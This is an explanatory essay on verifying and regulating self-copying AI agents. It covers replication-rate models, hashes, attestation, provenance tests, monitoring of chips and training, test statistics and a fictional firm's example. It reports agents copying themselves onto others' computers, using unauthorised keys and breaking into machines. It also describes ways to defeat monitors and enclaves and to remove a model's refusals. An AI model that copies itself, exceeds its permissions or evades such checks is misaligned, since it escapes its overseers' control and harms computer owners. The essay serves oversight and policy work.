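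Registering agents may also be easier to introduce in the United States than licensing models. The executive order of June 2026 does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but Blycha and colleagues argue that registering an agent already in use differs from licensing a new model, and that companies could agree to registration by contract. The researchers plan to use simulations to measure how much the scheme would reduce unlawful acts.

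### When the weights are already public

An authority can withdraw approval of a hosted model, and the provider can switch the model off the same day. If the authority withdraws approval of an open-weight model, law-abiding companies will probably stop using it, but nobody can recall the saved copies or rely on their safeguards. The authority's most important decision about an open-weight model is therefore whether to allow its release.

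Closely supervising the most advanced hosted models does not solve this problem for long, because capable open-weight models trail them by months. In Palisade's May 2026 study, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B did better than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, although Claude had to install a larger model. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities its agents showed in July.

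Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July attack, it sent the attackers' commands to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The same model completed every step of Anthropic's worm experiment, so keeping it off the public internet would have hindered both attackers and defenders. Providers could reduce the need for open weights in such investigations by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing some safeguards for them.

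Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of models, also doubt that governments could enforce licences for building them. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, they point out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement. A government could monitor data centres for large training runs, but as training gets cheaper it would have to watch ever smaller runs, which would require increasingly severe surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

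Narayanan and Kapoor's example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the lowest and highest prices in their essay, $1.44 and $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost about $800,000 to $2.3 million. They conclude that licensing would at most "buy a few years of time". They also think it could make AI less safe, because if only a few companies could build the best models, thousands of applications would share the same security flaws.

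Supporters of licensing can accept much of this and still argue that delay and higher costs are useful. A delay of a few years would give people time to repair many vulnerable computers and improve monitoring. Higher costs also reduce the number of people who can attempt something dangerous at any one time, even if they don't deter anyone with enough money.

This reply was stronger when the essay appeared. If open models trail hosted ones by months, refusing to approve one release may gain only months, unless other countries do the same. Even a short delay is useful if companies use it to protect their systems. The case for controls on credentials, accounts and rented machines is stronger, because they don't require a government to know who is training a model and are useful even if they sometimes fail.

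### How quickly copies must be removed

A group of copies keeps growing only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working successor before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to the number of people each infected person infects.

Suppose each copy sets up a new working copy every 10 days on average and survives for an average of 15 days. It then makes an average of 15/10 = 1.5 new working copies. If owners and cloud companies get better at finding copies and remove them after an average of 8 days, each makes only 8/10 = 0.8. The table shows what happens to 100 original copies.

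| Generation | Copies, if each makes 1.5 successors | Copies, if each makes 0.8 successors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 |
| 1st | 150 | 80 |
| 2nd | 225 | 64 |
| 5th | 759 | 33 |
| 10th | 5,767 | 11 |

In the second case, the group dies out after about 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 copies in total, including the originals. They could still do a lot of damage, but the copying would end without anyone having to find every copy at once.

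Several weak measures can together have the same effect. Suppose each copy would otherwise make 1.5 successors, but customer checks block a quarter of the attempts to set up a new copy, and better alerts shorten the average copy's life by a third. Each copy then makes 1.5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75 successors. Neither measure alone would have brought the number below one.

These figures are only illustrative, because neither Palisade's experiment nor the one by Guan and colleagues shows how quickly real administrators would remove the copies. Some copies could also last much longer than the average. One that survived for a year on a forgotten computer would make about 36 successors at the example's rate, so a few neglected machines could keep a group going.

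The calculation assumes that copies work independently. Crawley and Tanaka published a model in October 2026 of what might happen if they cooperate. In each period, the group makes a joint attempt to expand. If the attempt succeeds, the group adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. Whether or not it succeeds, the group loses a fraction μ of its members. It therefore grows if its chance of success is greater than μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success rises with the number of agents, N:

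p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate a laboratory measured for a group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. The group would need a 20% success rate to replace its losses, so it would shrink. With β at 0.035, doubling the group to 32 agents lowers the failure rate only from 90% to about 88%. But the gains continue as the group gets larger, and it reaches the 20% success rate at

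16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents.

A group larger than that would grow, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

The threshold of 463 agents is sensitive to β and is not a forecast. Doubling β lowers the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and do not claim that any current group of agents is near a threshold. They assume that agents in large groups are no more likely to be caught and that computing power never runs short. The first assumption is doubtful, since Hugging Face detected the attack by 700 agents within days.

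The evidence on how much cooperation helps is mixed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents in the July incident achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But in Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents, the group was no more efficient than independent agents where both searched the same code.

Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to test gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments, and to repeat the tests for each new generation of models. The case for doing so holds even if their numbers are wrong. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. A licensing authority could adopt this idea by approving an agent only for use in groups no larger than those the developer has tested.

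## What a regulator would have to verify

An authority that approved an agent only for small groups, or only with certain credentials, would have to check that people keep to those conditions. It would mostly start from what firms report about themselves. To rely on those reports, it would need evidence for four claims:

- **Identity:** the running model is the approved one, or a descendant that somebody has declared.
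- **Training:** any later training was as declared.
- **Copies:** no undeclared copies are running elsewhere.
- **Behaviour:** the complete system, including its scaffolding and credentials, respects the ban.

Perfect evidence for one claim may not help a regulator verify the others. For example, an agent running on exactly the approved weights can still copy them to a stranger's computer.

Most research on these questions concerns agreements between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. In the September 2026 call published by the President of Finland, national leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", among other things.

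### Is it the approved model?

The simplest evidence that a firm's weights are the approved ones is a matching *cryptographic hash*, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A common type, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hash of the firm's weights matches the one on the authority's list, the authority can treat the files as identical.

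A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match because it doesn't show why the weights changed. Firms often store weights at lower precision so that a model fits on a cheaper chip, which changes the hash just as malicious fine-tuning would. The authority would therefore need a separate entry for every declared version, including any add-on files.

People also need to know that a list of hashes is genuine. A developer can sign the list with a secret digital key, and anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this, and NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its catalogue. An authority could sign its list of approved versions in the same way. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe or that a firm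 is using it.

*Attestation* can link the files to a running machine. Many processors can run software in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a signature that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. This protection can also cover several connected AI chips.

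*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the signed software contains the hashes of the expected model files and won't load any others. Someone checking the signature remotely can conclude that the machine started the right software and that this software would load only the approved weights. The firm doesn't have to show anyone the weights or its customers' data.

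The authority still has to know that it is checking the right machine. A firm could keep one attested server for inspectors and do its real work on another. Apple's solution for its own AI service, quoted in Willison (2024), is that customers' devices send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. A cloud company could similarly accept commands only from agents that attest to their model and scaffolding.

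Attestation is weakest when the party under inspection owns the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes an inexpensive attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. A firm that runs a model on its own premises has both, whereas a cloud company can keep its customers away from its servers. According to *Crypto x AI* (2026), designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep these systems fast. The performance overhead is under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

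Attestation is available, but not widely. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer it through their ordinary model services, although the underlying technology was already in commercial use. Ansari thinks they could add it within two to three years. Microsoft has gone further with a confidential service that publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

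A provider could in principle avoid relying on trusted hardware by attaching a *zero-knowledge proof* to each answer. This is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, and it reveals nothing about the weights. Researchers have done this for small models. Ansari reports that proofs for the largest models would take far too much computing to be commercially viable, and that the method probably needs another five to ten years of research.

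### Tracing a model's ancestors

Because fine-tuning changes the hash, a regulator that finds an unfamiliar model needs another way to tell whether it descends from an approved one. Developers start training from random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models share an origin.

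One test of whether two models had separate starting points measures how well the internal units of one line up with the units in the same positions in the other. It then shuffles the first model's units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, and measures again. If the models had separate starting points, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one, and the probability of it beating all of 99 shuffles would be 1 in 100.

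The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models. It worked even for a model trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2. Someone hiding a model's origin can also shuffle the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches up the units first. This test is harder to fool, but its probabilities are less exact.

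Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned several such methods into a free tool that needs only a small sample of the weights. In their main test, it found the correct parent of all 13 derived models and produced no false positives. An outsider can't see a hosted model's weights, so Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the answers of the suspect model, its possible parent and some unrelated models. They caught 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were derived. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

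None of the tests based on weights can detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers starts from its own random weights. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) proposes that developers subtly mark their models' output so that a model trained on it can be recognised later. This only helps if the developer marked the output before it was used for training.

A positive result shows which family a model belongs to, but not whether its safeguards survived. A version trained to stop refusing requests is as much a descendant of the approved model as one that a hospital fine-tuned on radiological images. The tests are more useful for finding undeclared descendants, of which there are probably many. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the site held nearly three million models in July 2026.

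### Was the later training as declared?

A developer can declare what data and chips it used and how long training took. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so an authority could check whether a declared training run fits those records. But the records are fairly crude evidence. For example, an authority couldn't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

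In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough scheme. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in use, and the developer would keep a full account of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, ask the developer to show which declared run each saved record came from, and repeat short stretches of that run to check that the results matched. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large data centre without inspectors knowing.

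Random inspection works well against large violations but poorly against small ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and secretly uses 100 of them for forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all 100. If the company uses only one chip, the inspectors have a 97% chance of missing it.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the training runs Shavit wanted to catch, which occupy thousands of chips for months. The earlier example of fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model took 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 21 hours of work for one data-centre chip at a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A model that size would need several chips to hold it, so the work would finish sooner.

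Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can fail without undermining the others. One uses security features inside the chips, another uses external taps on the network between chips, and a third uses external sensors to measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but they work best when a violation needs many accomplices, and one engineer can fine-tune a model alone.

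Newer experiments try to detect training on individual chips, which could catch smaller violations. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chips' built-in sensors and identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The operator's own software reads those sensors, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an operator could replay old readings from permitted work. It therefore uses the inspector's own probe on the power supply.

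Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used such a probe to record a chip's declared work, then set a monitor to flag anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. However, the test covered only one chip and a tiny model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson also didn't test whether the monitor would catch an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise.

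Someone who can interfere with the original recording can disable the monitor. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5% of the five-second samples in one part of the recording would exceed it. When he added 18 samples (90 seconds) of training to the 340 already there, training made up just over 5% of the total and the alarm level rose to match. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no false alarms that might have warned an inspector.

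False alarms could be a problem too. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore brief alarms or combine the results from many chips, and either would make it easier to hide a short fine-tuning run.

### Are there copies elsewhere?

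A regulator can look for undeclared copies by comparing a firm's computing capacity with the work it declares. For example, a firm with 100 chips has 2,400 chip-hours a day. If it declares 2,000 chip-hours of customers' requests, and sensors show that the chips were idle for another 300, the remaining 100 chip-hours are unexplained. That is enough to run four copies of a one-chip model all day.

This kind of *inference accounting* depends on precise measurements. If the sensors are accurate only to within 3% of capacity, 72 chip-hours could go undetected, enough for three copies. Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go unnoticed within the sensors' margin of error. They think chip features or network taps might be precise enough, but neither is ready for this use.

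A network device could provide a more detailed record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The inspectors wouldn't need to keep the traffic itself, which protects customers' privacy. But the proposal does not cover undeclared computers, and a copy that an agent installs on somebody else's machine would run on one.

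For hosted models, the authority could try to prevent the first copy of the weights from leaving the provider's servers. An attacker who controls a server might smuggle the weights out by hiding them in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether the model could properly have given those answers, allowing for the small variations that occur when the same model runs twice. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and expect it to add little cost. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

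Several proposals would instead track the chips. One is the Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has been considering and which is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes how a chip's location could be checked under the bill through inspections, statements from the company, or signals from the chip. Timing a signal can put a firm limit on the chip's distance because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds of a query, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

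The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version passed in committee in March requires only one of the possible measures and allows inspections to be "periodic". Rehman is right that predictable inspections are weak, because a firm can move its chips before the inspectors arrive. Even if a regulator knows where a chip is, it can't tell from the location which model the chip is running.

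A regulator could do more with chips that need regular permission to keep working. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes that an authority license a limited amount of computing at a time, after which the chip would need a new permission. The authority could stop an unauthorised copy running on such a chip by withholding the next permission. Whoever issues the permissions would have great power over everyone else's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

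All these measures can miss a small model, because it can run on a single rented chip or even on household devices. To find every copy, an authority would have to monitor consumer devices. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale computing out of their proposals, partly to limit government intrusion. That seems the right choice for a treaty on the largest models, but it means no available method could confirm that a small open-weight model has no undeclared copies.

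### What clean test runs can show

To check whether a complete system respects the ban, the authority can run it many times and count violations. The earlier calculation for 300 runs works for any number of independent runs. If the system violates the ban in a fraction *p* of them, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

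(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 violations in a million uses. The table is based on runs that each take half an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on violation rate | Violations this allows in a million uses | Cost of the test |
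|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $3 million |

The true rate might be zero. The bound only means that a system with a rate above it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

Real test runs are rarely independent. If examiners write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times, they have 3,000 runs but may have learned little more than they would from 30. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

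*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If ρ is 1, the runs are worth only 30 and the bound is about 10%. Palisade's results suggest that ρ can be high, since one model refused most of the time with two targets and never with another.

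The bound also covers only the kinds of scenario the examiners tested. Violations in real use may come in groups, because when agents can exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, one agent's decision can influence hundreds of others.

Each modified system needs its own test runs. If 1,000 firms each modified the same approved model, establishing the 0.1% bound for every version would take three million runs and cost about $3 million at the prices in the table, which the firms could easily afford between them. But if 100 of the 1,000 systems had a true violation rate of 0.1%, about five of those would still get through 3,000 runs without a violation.

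Monitoring after approval can provide many more runs in realistic conditions, but any violation at that stage happens in real use. If a system completes 100,000 real jobs and a perfect monitor finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate falls to 0.003%. If the monitor would catch only half of all violations, the bound is twice as high.

This kind of monitoring raises the strongest privacy objections because it requires records of what customers asked an agent to do. Ansari notes that watching individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than watching training runs. According to the same paper, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring records for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of storage, while Google's standard period is 90 days. If an authority began investigating four months after an incident, the records might no longer exist. The authority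 could require firms to keep only the commands that start machines or move large files, which would reveal far less about customers.

### Can a developer prove compliance?

Russell would make no exception for providers who cannot show that their systems are safe. "If that's not possible, so be it," he told the Senate. If showing safety requires a mathematical proof that a system will never copy itself without permission, no provider of a current language model could do it.

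Part of the difficulty is that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever copy itself. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose a perfect checker for copying existed. Take any program that doesn't copy itself and add an instruction to copy itself after it finishes. The modified program will copy itself only if the original finishes, so the checker would also show whether the original finishes, which Turing proved impossible to determine for every program.

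This rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. A regulator could also reject any program that comes without a proof, even if some of those programs are safe. Russell's long-term plan for computers that run only provably safe programs depends on this approach. The technique, *proof-carrying code*, relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. He acknowledges that few people use it so far, and that research on formal proofs of correctness has had little contact with AI.

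For language models, the more immediate obstacle is that nobody knows how to state the ban as a property of the weights, which contain no information about who owns a machine or has agreed to the copying. Even if somebody could define that property, they would have to prove it for billions of numbers that no engineer designed individually.

Proving limits on what the model is permitted to do is much easier. Suppose a separate program checks the agent's requests, as in Blycha and colleagues' scheme, and this gatekeeper holds the only key to the cloud account. It keeps a count of machines, beginning at one. It starts another machine only if the count is below five, then adds one to the count. The count can therefore never exceed five, regardless of the agent's requests or how anyone has fine-tuned the model. A real gatekeeper would also have to handle failed requests and several requests at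 once, but engineers can prove properties of programs like this.

The gatekeeper also suits the other methods of verification because it is short and seldom changes. An inspector can read it, approve its hash and require attestation that it is running. Doing the same for weights and scaffolding would be inconvenient because they change too often. Much of what a firm would need already exists. Ansari found that all four providers offer ways to restrict an agent's actions, and that OpenAI supplies a ready-made isolated environment, while the others mostly leave customers to build their own. Ansari expects such controls to be harder to defeat by retraining the model if they are outside it.

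The proof holds only if the gatekeeper is the only way to get a machine. It doesn't cover an agent that finds another key or breaks into a computer, and OpenAI's agents did both in July. Even so, a narrow proof combined with test results seems a reasonable interpretation of Russell's demand. The provider would prove that the system can't exceed its permissions through the gatekeeper, give statistical evidence that it rarely tries another route, and state openly that this evidence is weaker than the proof.

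### A worked example

Pellworth, a fictional haulage firm, uses an approved open-weight model with 27 billion parameters to manage its servers. It fine-tunes the model on two years of its administrators' commands, declares this to the authority and registers the new hashes. The modified system completes 3,000 clean test runs. Pellworth then runs it on a cloud company's attested machines, where a gatekeeper limits it to five machines. The table shows which checks would catch five later problems.

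| What goes wrong | Hashes and attestation | Training records | Tests before use | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declared fine-tuning has accidentally weakened the model's refusals | No | No | Yes, if violations are common enough | Only limits the effects |
| An engineer later trains out the remaining refusals without telling anyone | Yes | Probably not | Only if Pellworth repeats them | Only limits the effects |
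| A contractor gives the agent a second key with no limit | Only if they cover the agent's credentials | No | No | No |
| The agent asks for a sixth machine | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| The agent breaks into a stranger's computer and installs a copy | No | No | Perhaps | No |

Only a test of the modified system can reveal the accidental weakening, because Pellworth declared everything correctly and its hashes and training records are in order. After the engineer's secret fine-tuning, the old test results still look good, but the new weights don't match the registered hash, so the attested software won't load them. If the engineer moves the agent to an ordinary server to get around this, the cloud company would have to notice that the attestation is missing.

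The contractor's key is probably the most likely of the five, because it takes only a minute of carelessness and changes neither the model nor the gatekeeper. The best protection is a limit on the cloud account, which applies whichever key the agent uses.

None of this is very expensive for Pellworth. Five machines at $2 an hour cost $87,600 a year, so an attestation overhead of 7% would add about $6,100. Testing four new versions a year would cost $12,000 in computing, plus the salaries of the people who write the scenarios and read the results. The same tests would be a much heavier burden for a hobbyist with one machine.

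If the agent installs a copy on a stranger's computer, all of Pellworth's own machines still pass inspection. The authority would probably learn of the copy from the stranger. If the agent had copied Pellworth's fine-tuned weights, their hash would match the registered version, and the authority could trace the copy to Pellworth. But if the agent had downloaded the original model from a public website, the hash would match every other unmodified copy and wouldn't identify the firm.
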